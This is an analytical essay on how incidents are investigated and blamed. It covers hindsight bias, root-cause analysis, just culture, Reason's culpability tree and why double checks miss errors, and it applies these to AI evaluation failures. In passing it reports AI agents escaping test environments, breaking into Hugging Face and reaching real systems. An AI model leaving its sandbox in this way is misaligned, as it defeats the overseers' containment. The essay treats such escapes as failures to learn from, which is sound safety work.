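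In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might work. OpenAI could try this with its on-call staff's advice on 27 June that there was no need to stop the run. The advice looks bad now partly because everyone knows that agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. OpenAI could disguise the details of that day's alert, mix it with alerts that were not followed by an incident, and ask experienced responders from elsewhere which runs they would stop. If most of them let the run continue, the advice was ordinary, and the problem probably lay in the guidance or in what the staff could see.

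Using several reviewers protects against error less than it seems to. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists reviewed 48 reports and agreed more often than chance would predict about the quality of care and the presence of human error. But reviewers who all know that a patient died may agree because they share the same bias. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992) reports a talk by Frederick Cheney, one of the researchers in the 1991 experiment, about pairs of experts who had read the same insurance claims. Their agreement was fair to good overall but only slight when the injury was temporary. At the same meeting, the speaker from a British enquiry into deaths after surgery said the enquiry had given up looking for the "causes" of anaesthetic deaths because reviewers' judgements varied too much.

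### Where the search for causes stops

Even an investigator without these biases has to decide when to stop. They could trace the open connection at Irregular to the engineer, then to the deadline, then to a developer's release date, and then to competition between AI companies. Nothing in the events marks one of these as the root. *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, by the Danish safety researcher Rasmussen, argues that identifying causes after an accident depends on a pragmatic "stop-rule". An investigator may stop because the evidence runs out, because they have reached something that someone can fix, or because the latest answer looks familiar enough to need no further explanation.

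A pragmatic rule for where to stop suits an investigation meant to prevent future errors, but it is a problem when the person applying it has an interest in going no further. Sometimes the stopping point is chosen before the investigation begins. METR and Redwood Research could not have traced the Hugging Face incident back to what staff saw in May, because OpenAI had limited their review to seven days in July.

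According to *Unreliable numbers*, the search for a root cause typically stops at a human operator, often because that is the first point where the explanation feels complete, since everyone knows that people make mistakes. The equipment can also make the operator look more responsible than she was. Suppose a nurse types 50 into an infusion pump, notices the error and tries to change it to 5, but the pump doesn't register the correction. The log will show that she entered 50. An investigator who trusts the log will attribute the error to her typing and never examine the pump.

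Investigators' expectations also affect their findings from the start. The safety researchers Reiman and Rollenhagen cite Erik Hollnagel's phrase "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Every investigation manual is based on a model of how accidents happen, and investigators who follow the manual look for the kinds of cause in that model. If a developer's incident form has a box for the engineer's error but none for the deadline, the developer will mostly record engineers' errors as causes.

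The instruments in use also affect which cause reviewers identify. Reviewers of the American insurance claims most often attributed serious injuries to inadequate ventilation, meaning that the patient had not breathed enough. Cheney said he rarely saw that cause when staff had used a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. This is probably because the oximeter shows directly that oxygen is low, while reviewers of the other cases had to infer what had gone wrong.

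This makes it risky to count causes across many reports. *Safer Systems* describes how safety specialists in the 1970s mostly saw accidents as uncontrolled releases of energy, but from the 1980s increasingly explained them by what people had done or failed to do. The specialists had changed what they looked for, and workers probably had not become much more careless.

Suppose someone reads 100 airline accident reports and finds that 90 list the pilot as a cause. The count shows how often investigators name pilots. It doesn't show that pilots contributed more than designers or managers, because a pilot is present at nearly every accident, while a designer's decision may have been made decades earlier. The count also leaves out safe flights. If pilots make the same error on thousands of flights and recover, something else must also go wrong for that error to cause a crash. And the accidents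 pilots prevent are never reported, so an airline could not tell from the count whether it would be safer with fewer pilots in the cockpit.

The findings do not determine the remedy either. Lundberg (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, notes that earlier research had identified cognitive and political biases that lead investigators away from simply fixing the causes they find. He adds that safety researchers seldom apply their own accident models to investigations themselves. Yet investigators also have deadlines and managers, and may skip an interview under the same pressures that lead an engineer to skip a check.

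### What hospitals have done with their analyses

The Joint Commission has required American hospitals to investigate serious incidents with root-cause analysis since the 1990s, long enough to ask what they have gained from it.

Root-cause analysis is meant to look past individuals, but hospitals have often used the results to retrain them. Kellogg and colleagues reviewed 302 of these analyses. According to *It's time to step it up*, most of the solutions they found were training, process changes, or reminders of existing policy, which safety specialists regard as mostly weak. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* adds that the analyses rarely led to a thorough redesign of a process and most often tried to fix individuals.

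*It's time to step it up* gives several reasons why root-cause analysis disappoints. Teams often lack safety expertise and independence from the organisation they are investigating. They may settle on the first cause they find, such as a nurse not following a procedure, without asking how the procedure fitted into her working day. Many rely only on interviews and meetings and never watch the work itself. They also struggle to meet strict deadlines and to turn their findings into recommendations that people carry out.

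Others object to the method itself. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of investigations in community mental health services, reports that the main criticism of root-cause analysis is that it oversimplifies, since its name suggests that a single cause leads in a straight line to the event. Researchers in that field say investigators rarely find a root cause for a suicide and the method does not suit events that are both rare and complex.

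Defenders can reply that most of these faults lie in how hospitals use root-cause analysis. A trained, independent team with enough time might do much better. A hospital that retrains a nurse when it could have changed the pump has chosen a poor remedy, but the finding that prompted it may be sound.

The best example for defenders of root-cause analysis may be the British campaign against MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics. *Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia* describes a cornerstone of that successful campaign, in which the patient's own clinical team carried out a root-cause analysis of every bloodstream infection. A hospital abroad tried to copy this arrangement in 2010, but its frontline staff did not take ownership of the analyses, so they took place only after the infection-control team began to run them. The campaign supports the view that root-cause analysis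 can work when someone takes responsibility for it, but the campaign also had other parts, so its success cannot be credited to the analyses alone.

The wider evidence for and against root-cause analysis is thin. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* says that researchers have not rigorously studied whether the method works. *Investigating the investigations*, a study of senior healthcare leaders' views, notes that Australian hospitals still have patient suicides and operations on the wrong part of the body, although root-cause analysis is their main method of investigation. But nobody knows how many there would have been without it. The case for strong actions also rests more on sound engineering reasoning than on trials. To test it, researchers could introduce a strong action at different times in different hospitals and compare how often the event it is meant to prevent recurs.

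A single hospital can learn very little from its own record, because the worst events are rare. If an event happens on average λ times a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is

P(no events) = e^(−λt).

If a surgical error happens about once every five years (λ = 0.2), a hospital has an 82% chance of getting through the next year without a repeat, even if its remedy is useless. The chance of having no repeats with a useless remedy falls to 5% after about 15 years. Fifteen similar hospitals using the same remedy could collect the same evidence in one year. MRSA infections were a better test because there were enough of them to measure a change in the rate.

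AI evaluators face the same problem on a different scale. Suppose models leave the exercise in one of every 10,000 runs, the upper limit of Irregular's estimate. The company would need about 30,000 runs in a row without an exit to have good evidence that a remedy had lowered the rate. It could reach that number over several releases, but each new model may behave differently from the last. Irregular would learn faster by counting how often a check finds an open connection, because a connection can be open in many runs without a model using it.

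### When a systemic finding is too vague to be wrong

So far the evidence mostly supports those who think that investigators blame individuals too readily, but some investigators lean towards blaming systems. *Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors* finds that most of the official British inquiries it examined concentrated on organisations and the wider health system, even when they were investigating wrongdoing by particular people. The Kerr/Haslam inquiry, into the conduct of two psychiatrists, was a partial exception. Counsel for the patients told the inquiry that the failures were mainly "personality failures".

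This pattern may have an innocent explanation, since a court or professional regulator may already have dealt with the doctor, leaving the inquiry to ask why nobody stopped him earlier. But a systemic finding can also be convenient. Blaming "poor communication" embarrasses no one in particular and commits no one to spending money, so managers can easily accept it even if they would resist a finding that they had ignored three warnings.

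Staff notice this weakness too. *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* reports interviews about a newer, systems-based approach to incidents. All the interviewees thought it more robust than root-cause analysis, but some worried that it might not account adequately for human error. Frontline clinicians and managers raised this worry more often than people who carried out reviews. The interviewees' preference for the new approach is encouraging, but it doesn't show that fewer patients came to harm.

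A vague finding can also be impossible to refute. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that major accidents have proved the prevailing ideas about safety wrong, at least until someone reinterpreted the accident in hindsight to fit those ideas. "Weak safety culture" is especially easy to fit to any outcome. Someone who believes the culture is weak can take an accident as proof, and can put the absence of one down to luck or to a weakness that has yet to show itself. They can also read few problem reports as a sign that staff were afraid to speak, and many as a sign that the place was full of problems.

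To make such a finding testable, investigators should name a condition that someone could have observed before the event, explain how that condition made the error more likely, and say what evidence would count against the finding. The hypothetical findings below concern an evaluation company that left a test environment open.

| Vague finding | Testable version | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
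| Weak safety culture | Staff reported open connections three times last year, and managers did not reply | Records show that managers replied and had the connections closed |
| Poor communication | The order form did not ask whether the test needed the internet, so engineers guessed | The form asked, the client answered no, and the engineer had read the answer |
| Time pressure | Engineers left the environment open more often when they had less than a day to set it up | They left it open equally often when they had a week |

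The company can check the first two versions against records or by interviewing staff. The third needs a comparison. Suppose the company examines 400 past runs and finds that engineers had less than a day to prepare 100 of them. They left 12 of those environments open, or 12%, and 9 of the other 300, or 3%. That difference supports the finding. If they had instead left 36 of the other 300 open, the rate would be 12% in both groups, and the company would have to look for another explanation. Whoever sorts the runs by preparation time should not know which environments were left open, because hindsight could influence the sorting.

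Investigators should test a finding against an individual in the same way. Suppose one engineer prepared 50 of the 400 runs and left 10 open (20%), while her colleagues left 11 of their 350 open (about 3%). She may be careless or badly trained, or her manager may have given her most of the urgent work. The investigator should compare her rushed runs with her colleagues' rushed runs before concluding that she is careless or badly trained.

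## When should an individual be held responsible?

Suppose an investigator compares only rushed runs and finds that one engineer still leaves environments open far more often than her colleagues. Time pressure doesn't explain the difference, and many managers would want to discipline her. Some critics think safety specialists have made such discipline too hard. Christakis (2008), in *Don't just blame the system*, objects that the systems approach to medical error suggests that nobody is or can be responsible.

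The argument for individual responsibility has three premises: some people make errors or break rules far more often than their peers, these people could have acted differently, and people take less care when nobody faces a penalty. The premises support different responses. If an engineer makes many errors that she can't help, the company has reason to retrain her or give her other work, but punishing her would be unfair and probably useless.

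### Do a few people cause most of the errors?

The largest studies of this question concern doctors. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Bismark and colleagues, 2016) found that about 1% of American doctors accounted for 32% of paid malpractice claims between 2005 and 2014. *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) found that about 3% of Australian doctors accounted for 49% of patients' formal complaints over a decade.

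These figures seem to describe a small group of dangerous doctors, but chance alone can concentrate errors on a few people. Imagine 100 equally careful reviewers who make an average of 0.5 errors each per year. If the errors occur independently, they follow a Poisson distribution, in which the probability that a reviewer makes exactly *k* errors is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, with λ = 0.5.

If 100 equally careful reviewers make 50 errors in total, about 61 of them will make no errors, 30 will make one, and 9 will make two or more. Those 9 will make about 20 of the errors, or 39%. A manager who saw that 9% of the staff had caused 39% of the errors might well start disciplinary proceedings, even though those 9 were as careful as everyone else.

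The same formula gives a rough check on the American figures. If events occur purely by chance, people with two or more account for a share of 1 − e^(−λ) of all events. The United States has about 880,000 doctors, so λ, the average number of paid claims per doctor over the ten years, was about 0.075. By chance alone, doctors with repeated claims would have accounted for about 7% of all paid claims, but they actually accounted for 32%.

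Hyman, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, ran a more careful version of this test. They simulated claims that fell on doctors at random, at rates that differed only between states. By chance alone, 963 doctors would have had exactly two paid claims over five years, and 16 would have had three or more. The actual numbers were 3,246 and 883. A doctor's record also predicted later claims. Of the doctors with no paid claim in one five-year period, 3.3% had at least one in the next, compared with 12.4% of those with one earlier claim and 37% of those with three or more.

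Chance therefore can't explain the concentration among doctors, but case mix (differences in the work people do) might explain some of it. *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators* reports 112 complaints per 1,000 years of practice for Australian surgeons and 75 for general practitioners, but this doesn't show that surgeons are 50% more careless. Specialty doesn't explain all of the concentration, though. In Illinois, Hyman's team found that doctors with an earlier claim had roughly three times the risk of a later one in high-risk specialties, and four times the risk in other specialties, compared with doctors without an earlier claim.

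The researchers did not know how many patients each doctor saw or how ill those patients were. They argue that each doctor serves as their own control, because a doctor's practice usually stays much the same from year to year. But a surgeon who takes the hardest cases year after year for a decade may attract claims in both periods while operating very well.

Complaints and claims are also imperfect measures of error. Nearly a quarter of the Australian complaints concerned communication, and the agencies that handled them generally did not rule on whether they had merit.

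To learn why some of its reviewers make more errors, an organisation needs repeated data, including how many opportunities for error each person had. The table shows what to expect under each explanation.

| Comparison | Chance | Case mix | Carelessness or lack of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's errors among last year's worst reviewers | Back to the average | Still high | Still high |
| Errors when managers assign work at random | Average | Average | Still high |
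| Misses when everyone checks the same planted faults | Average | Average | Still high |

The last two comparisons separate the person from the work, but they can't distinguish carelessness from a lack of skill. For that, the organisation would have to watch how people work, because a careless reviewer skips steps she knows how to do, while an untrained one does every step and still misses the fault. *Doctors With Multiple Malpractice Claims, Disciplinary Actions, and Complaints* (Studdert, 2017) suggests studying the type and timing of repeated events. For example, several in a short period may point to a crisis in someone's life, and several involving one procedure may point to a gap in competence.

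Studdert also warns that a bad record can indicate higher risk without showing which individuals will err next. In the study by Hyman's team, 83% of the doctors with a paid claim in the later period had none in the earlier one. The 1,214 doctors with three or more earlier claims made up only about 1% of those with a later claim, so removing all of them would barely have reduced the overall problem.

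An organisation that lists its worst performers can also accuse the wrong people. Suppose that 90 reviewers average 0.5 errors a year and another 10 average one. About 11 people will make two or more errors in a year, and only two or three of them will belong to the error-prone group.

Chance can make punishment look effective, too. In the example with 100 equally careful reviewers, the 9 with the most errors averaged about 2.2 each. The next year they will average 0.5, whether their manager reprimands them, retrains them or does nothing. A manager who reprimanded them would see errors fall by more than three quarters and might conclude that reprimands work. To find out whether they do, the organisation would have to compare reprimanded reviewers with similar reviewers who were not reprimanded.

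If the data show that one person is much more error-prone than her peers at the same work, her employer should act even if she isn't at fault. In *Personal accountability in healthcare*, Wachter (2012) quotes the surgeon Lucian Leape, a founder of the patient safety movement, as saying that doctors who harm patients deserve compassion and help, but should not care for patients if they remain a danger. Taking someone off safety-critical work requires good evidence of risk, and punishing her also requires evidence that she chose badly.

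### Could the person have acted differently?

Nobody chooses to have a slip or a lapse, so the threat of a penalty can't deter one directly. The threat may encourage precautions, such as reading a network address aloud before saving it, but an organisation can usually teach these without threatening anyone.

Non-compliance does involve a choice, though the alternatives may have been poor. Safety specialists commonly distinguish four kinds.

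| Kind | Why the person breaks the rule | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | The shortcut has become normal and nobody enforces the rule | Most evaluators tick a box for a check they have not run |
| Situational | The circumstances make the rule hard or impossible to follow | The rule requires a second engineer, and none is on shift |
| Optimising | The person wants something beyond the task, such as excitement or an easier evening | An evaluator gives a model extra network access out of curiosity |
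| Exceptional | Something unusual happens and the rule seems wrong for it | An engineer shuts down a shared system without permission to stop an attack |

The optimising case is the easiest to punish fairly, because the evaluator could easily have followed the rule. In the situational case, the engineer's only alternative may be to refuse the work, which is a lot to ask of a junior employee unless managers have said they will support a refusal. Managers who tolerated routine non-compliance share responsibility for it. If they punish one person for something they let everyone do, she will reasonably feel that she was punished for getting caught. In the exceptional case, the engineer may deserve thanks, but she should still have to explain what she did.

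The same act can fit more than one category, and an investigator often has to ask the person's colleagues how they normally work before classifying it. xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code review, but it did not say what the employee wanted or whether others had done the same, so readers cannot classify the act from the company's account.

Wachter describes a case in which he thinks a person clearly could have acted differently. A 36-year-old man hit his head playing basketball and went to a small rural hospital with no brain scanner. The emergency doctor twice asked a neurologist at a regional hospital to accept him, and the neurologist refused both times. Another doctor eventually accepted the patient, who grew much worse overnight. When called at home, the neurologist said he would see the patient in the morning. By then the man had died of a stroke that followed a torn artery.

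Wachter grants that a better system might have helped, and a rule giving the rural doctor the right to transfer a patient probably would have. But Wachter still sees the neurologist's refusal to come in as a personal failing. The neurologist had a defence, since a colleague had read the brain scan as normal. Wachter's judgement is sound if nearly all other neurologists would have gone in, knowing only what this one knew that night.

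### Three tests of culpability

Wachter's case requires judging where ordinary human error ends and unacceptable conduct begins. In a just culture, that judgement is based on the person's behaviour rather than the harm that followed.

David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, popularised a model with three categories of behaviour. Human error is inadvertent. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose danger the person does not see or wrongly thinks is justified. Wachter compares it to rolling through a stop sign at a quiet junction. Reckless behaviour is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. In this model, managers console people who make errors, coach people who take risky shortcuts, and punish only recklessness.

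Reason's culpability tree, from his 1997 book on organisational accidents, reaches a judgement through a series of questions:

1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, the act was sabotage.
2. Was the person under the influence of drink or drugs? If so, the investigator asks whether there was a medical reason, which would reduce the blame.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If so, the investigator asks whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. If it was, the person may have been reckless. If it wasn't, the system induced the violation.
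4. If the person did not knowingly break a procedure, might a similarly qualified colleague have done the same thing in the same circumstances? If not, and if poor training, selection or inexperience doesn't explain the act, the person may have been negligent.
5. If a colleague might have done the same, does the person have a history of unsafe acts? If so, the error is still blameless, but the person may need training or counselling.

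The fourth question, the substitution test, is what other competent people would have done, rather than whether the action was bad.

The tests can lead to quite different conclusions about the invented evaluator who ticked "isolation verified" without running the check. In each variant below, the route to the internet is open and the model escapes.

- **The forgotten check.** She prepares two environments that evening, checks one, and sincerely believes she has checked both.
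- **The habitual shortcut.** She knows that she hasn't run the check. It has passed every time for a year, most of her colleagues skip it when they are rushed, and she assumes that the network team closes every route anyway.
- **The ignored warning.** A colleague has told her that a route is open, and her manager has offered to postpone the run until morning. She ticks the box because she wants to finish that night.

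| Test | Forgotten check | Habitual shortcut | Ignored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of failure | Lapse | Routine non-compliance, with time pressure | Optimising non-compliance |
| Marx's behaviours | Human error | At-risk behaviour | Reckless behaviour |
| Reason's tree | Blameless error | System-induced if the check was unworkable, possibly reckless if it was workable | Reckless violation |
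| Substitution test | A colleague might easily do the same | Most colleagues did the same | A colleague would probably have waited |
| Likely response | Support her and automate the check | Coach the team, and change the form and the deadline | Discipline her and automate the check |

The tests give the same result for the forgotten check and the ignored warning, but not for the habitual shortcut. Under Marx's model, the question is what risk the evaluator perceived, and she thought there was almost none. Under Reason's tree, the question is whether she could have followed the procedure. If she had forty minutes to spare, the tree classifies her as possibly reckless, even though she saw no danger. If a company adopts only one of these models, that choice partly determines how it judges her.

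She would pass the substitution test because her colleagues skip the check too, yet a team in which everyone skips it is more dangerous than a team with one careless member. The result justifies both not singling her out and examining how her managers let the habit spread.

Marx's categories concern risk, but by making a false entry she also told whoever signed off the run that she had done something she had not. Other people rely on safety records, so a company may reasonably treat a false record more severely than a skipped step. This would be easier to justify if the form also had a box marked "not run" and managers did not punish people for using it.

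These answers would be the same if the route happened to be closed and the model stayed inside. To guard against outcome bias, the company could ask reviewers to classify her conduct before they learn whether the model escaped.

### When might penalties make people more careful?

In 2009, Wachter and another doctor, Peter Pronovost, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hospitals had become too reluctant to punish. Their main example was hand washing. Wachter wrote in *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (The Health Care Blog, 2009) that staff at most hospitals cleaned their hands 30% to 70% of the times they should, despite posters and gel dispensers every few feet. He concluded that not washing hands was no longer mainly a systems problem. He added that his own hospital would suspend him for not signing his paperwork, but would do nothing if he went five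 years without washing his hands.

Wachter and Pronovost did not want to punish honest errors, or people who had never learned the rule. They proposed penalties only when all six of these conditions hold:

- The safety problem is important.
- Strong evidence shows that following the practice reduces harm.
- Staff have learned about the practice and the evidence.
- The organisation has made the practice easy to follow and dealt with any unexpected side effects.
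- Staff understand what the organisation will hold them accountable for.
- The organisation has a fair and open way to audit compliance.

*Medical Error and Individual Accountability* (Neerukonda, 2011) reports that the proposed penalties for repeated breaches included education and the loss of hospital privileges for one or two weeks. Wachter and Pronovost wanted the same rules for doctors, nurses and technicians. American hospitals often disciplined nurses, whom they employed, but indulged doctors, who were mostly self-employed and could take their patients elsewhere.

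The isolation check in the invented case meets the first condition and might meet the second, but it fails at least two others. A forty-minute check is not easy on a deadline evening, and a form that accepts an unsupported tick provides nothing to audit. On this view, the developer would have to repair the process before punishing people for habitually skipping the check. Repairing the process can also make individual responsibility easier to establish. If the launch software tested the isolation itself, an evaluator could no longer skip the check out of habit. She would have to disable the software or feed it false information, which would be much better evidence of recklessness.

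Wachter and Pronovost offer a plausible argument that penalties would help, but little direct evidence. Low rates of hand washing after years of posters and dispensers suggest that those measures were not enough, but they don't show that suspensions would have worked better. Wachter wrote that he and Pronovost had not come across any hospital that enforced meaningful penalties for habitually breaking safety rules, so they had no results from hospitals to report. Davis Liu, a doctor who commented on the post, described a hospital where hand washing rose from 7% to between 85% and 90% after the chief executive began to confront staff in person. If the anecdote is accurate, confronting staff greatly increased hand washing without formal suspensions.

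Aviation is an imperfect comparison. Wachter asked the airline captain Chesley Sullenberger what would happen to a pilot who refused to complete a preflight checklist. Sullenberger replied that the co-pilot would not agree to take off and the pilot would lose his job. But pilots share the danger with their passengers, and checklists had been routine in aviation for decades, so it is hard to know how much of pilots' compliance comes from fear of dismissal.

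Fairness is also an argument for punishment, and it doesn't depend on deterrence. Reason thought a blanket amnesty would lack credibility with the workforce, because people who follow the rules resent watching others ignore them without consequence. He believed that severe sanctions for a few could protect the innocence of the many. This supports punishing the evaluator who ignored the warning even if nobody else would be tempted to copy her.

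### Who should draw the line?

In *Just Culture* (first published in 2007), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that such schemes concentrate on where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. He thinks it matters more who gets to draw it. Recklessness is a judgement that someone in a position of power makes, usually after seeing the outcome, and a manager, a regulator, a prosecutor and a colleague may all judge the same act differently. American prosecutors, for example, brought criminal charges against a Boeing pilot over a matter that others saw mainly as a corporate failure.

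Marx has changed his own categories, which gives Dekker some support. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021), Marx listed human error, negligent conduct, reckless conduct and knowing violations in 2001, and described five behaviours in 2019. The evaluator who took the habitual shortcut knowingly broke a rule, so in 2001 her conduct might have been classed as a knowing violation. Under the version with three behaviours, she needs coaching. The version her employer chooses could therefore affect whether she keeps her job.

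In practice, managers usually decide whether an individual is held responsible. PSNet's *Making Just Culture a Reality* describes a health system that sent 350 operational and clinical leaders to an eight-hour session with Marx to practise sorting behaviour into his three categories. Training may make managers more consistent, but it doesn't remove their interest in the result. A manager who set the deadline has a good reason to label as reckless what a colleague would consider a normal shortcut. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* reports that leaders can often define the three behaviours correctly while their organisation's personnel policies prescribe an unjust disciplinary process.

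Supporters of just culture can reply that if an organisation refuses to write down its criteria for discipline, managers will still dismiss people, with less to restrain them. Wachter and Pronovost add that when a profession won't discipline its members, legislators and regulators are likely to step in with cruder measures. Some cases are hard to judge, but not all of them are. An evaluator who forges a network log to hide an open route, for example, can't plausibly claim to be the victim of a manager's definitions.

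Both sides could accept a better procedure for classifying conduct. An AI developer could choose a panel in advance, excluding anyone who set the deadline or signed off the run. The panel could include working evaluators and someone from outside the company, and the person under review could appeal. The developer could also give two panels the same disguised cases to test whether decisions depend on who sits on the panel. If the panels often disagreed about which acts were reckless, the developer would have little justification for dismissing anyone based on one panel's decision.

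The procedure should also apply to managers. Wachter repeats a story about Jeannette Ives-Erickson, a nursing leader at an American teaching hospital, who would ask a nurse after a serious error whether she had done it on purpose. If the nurse said no, Ives-Erickson replied that she herself was at fault, because she was responsible for creating safe systems. Taken literally, her rule would excuse a nurse who had recklessly ignored a warning without meaning harm. But it makes the person with the most power to change the system answer for the error first, which few disciplinary policies do.

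### How fear affects reporting

Even a fair penalty does harm if it makes people hide their errors. The best-known evidence comes from *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of drug errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. Units whose nurses described good relationships and a supportive manager tended to have more recorded errors, although Edmondson had expected the better-run teams to make fewer.

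Edmondson suspected that the good teams had more recorded errors because they were more willing to talk about them, not because they made more. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, observed the units and interviewed their staff. His impressions of how openly each unit discussed mistakes closely matched the recorded rates. In the units with the fewest recorded errors, some nurses described a fear of blame and punishment.

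The study covered only eight units and did not change how any manager behaved, so it can't establish that fear caused the silence. Nobody knew the true number of errors in each unit either. Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who ranks people by recorded errors. If a developer counts the mistakes evaluators report about themselves, its most honest evaluators may look like its worst. If it punishes them, the count will fall because the others have learned to keep quiet.

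American aviation deals with this problem by limiting how the regulator can use people's reports of their own mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report unsafe events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can suspend a pilot's licence. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned. The FAA may not use the reports as evidence to penalise anyone, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the scheme does not cover.

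Reporting can also protect a pilot if the FAA learns about a violation in some other way, such as from radar data. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
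- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

The scheme is therefore narrower than an amnesty. In the invented case, leaving aside the harm to an outside company, it would protect the evaluator who forgot the check, but not the one who ignored a warning. Nor would it protect the one who took the habitual shortcut, since she skipped the check deliberately. This is a limitation, because a developer badly needs to hear about shortcuts that a whole team has adopted. Keeping reports out of disciplinary cases would still give the team some reason to report them.

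Separating reports from other evidence also lets a developer combine aviation's approach with Wachter and Pronovost's. The developer could base penalties on audits that cover everyone, but not on what people volunteer about themselves. An audit might then catch an evaluator who skipped the check even if she said nothing, and admitting it would not make a penalty more likely.

The runs in which Anthropic's models reached real systems went on for many hours. If an evaluator remembers on the way home that she never checked whether the model could reach real systems, she could still get the run stopped before the model does any harm. But if she expects to lose her job for admitting the lapse, she may wait and hope that the model can't reach them.

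## Why do sign-offs and second checks miss errors?

Many organisations that can't rely on people to report their own errors ask someone else to look for them, which is why an approval often needs two or more signatures. But American hospitals rank the double check among their weaker corrective actions, and simple arithmetic shows how two reviewers can catch barely more faults than one.

### The arithmetic of a second check

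Suppose two people review a developer's evaluation reports, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, meaning that neither reviewer is more or less likely to miss a fault the other missed, then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the faults will get past both reviewers.

In practice, people tend to miss the same things. Let *p* be the share of faults each reviewer misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same faults. Then

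P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors (*p* = 0.1) and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 3.7% of errors get past both (0.01 + 0.027). If each reviewer relaxes because the other is there, and misses 20%, then 8.8% get past both at the same correlation (0.04 + 0.048).

| Arrangement | Faults missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 100 |
| Two careful reviewers, independent | 10 |
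| Two careful reviewers, correlation 0.3 | 37 |
| Two relaxed reviewers, correlation 0.3 | 88 |

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if they never speak to each other, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 faults are hard, and each of two reviewers misses 60 of those and 40 of the 900 easy ones, or 10% overall. Working separately, they will both miss about 36 hard faults and 2 easy ones, 38 in total. A third reviewer with the same miss rates on hard and easy faults would reduce that to about 22. With only two reviewers, the total would be about 10 if the second still missed 10% of the faults but those misses were unrelated to the first reviewer's.

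A common-cause failure, in which one fault disables a system and its backups together, is the extreme case. In one DC-10 airliner accident, damage to a single part of the plane cut all three hydraulic lines, so the two spares were useless. Similarly, the A/B test of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shared a weakness with the model's training.

### How a second check can make people less careful

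After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American nuclear sites rushed to add guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could produce less security, and he gave three reasons. The first is common-mode error, his name for common-cause failure. For example, a guard might secretly work for the attackers. The second is social shirking, also called diffusion of responsibility, in which each guard does less because others are there to do the job. The third is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because the extra protection makes them feel safer. For example, a manager might shorten the time for a review because two people will now do it.

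The harm from shirking depends on how quickly each person's effort falls. Bunn (2004) compared several possibilities in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan. In Sagan's version, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or perhaps 0.95. The table shows the whole force's effectiveness, assuming that one successful guard is enough and that the guards succeed or fail independently.

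| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each multiplied by 0.85 | Each multiplied by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in every column. With six guards, the force is useless in Sagan's version and nearly perfect in the last one. Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data showing which column is closest to the truth. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. But a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, so it can't establish how much real guards shirk.

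Bunn suggested measuring it in mock attacks designed by people independent of the guards. Nuclear sites already hold such exercises, although the guards know when one is under way and may try harder than usual. A developer could similarly plant known faults in evaluation reports and compare the number of faults reviewers catch alone with the number they catch in pairs. The reviewers would have to agree to this in advance without knowing which reports contained the faults.

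Even conscientious reviewers can have reason to check less carefully when someone else is also checking. Suppose 5% of reports contain a fault, and the first reviewer catches 90% of these and never rejects a sound report. Only about 0.5% of the reports he approves are faulty, so the second reviewer has good reason to defer to him and spend her time on something more likely to need it. But if he passes doubtful reports because he expects her to catch any problems, each relies on the other for a careful check that neither is doing.

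Alarm fatigue, the habit of dismissing alarms after many false ones, may have affected Anthropic's reviewers of training environments. It can affect two reviewers at once if they use the same monitor. Long runs of correct results can have a similar effect. A nurse in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, asked why she should repeat the whole check when the dose had not changed over her last three shifts.

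### What happened when hospitals required a second check

Hospitals provide the best direct evidence, because many require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. In a study published in 2021, researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children at a hospital in Sydney. For most drugs, the hospital required an independent double check, in which the second nurse had to verify the order, the calculation and the prepared dose without the first nurse saying what to expect.

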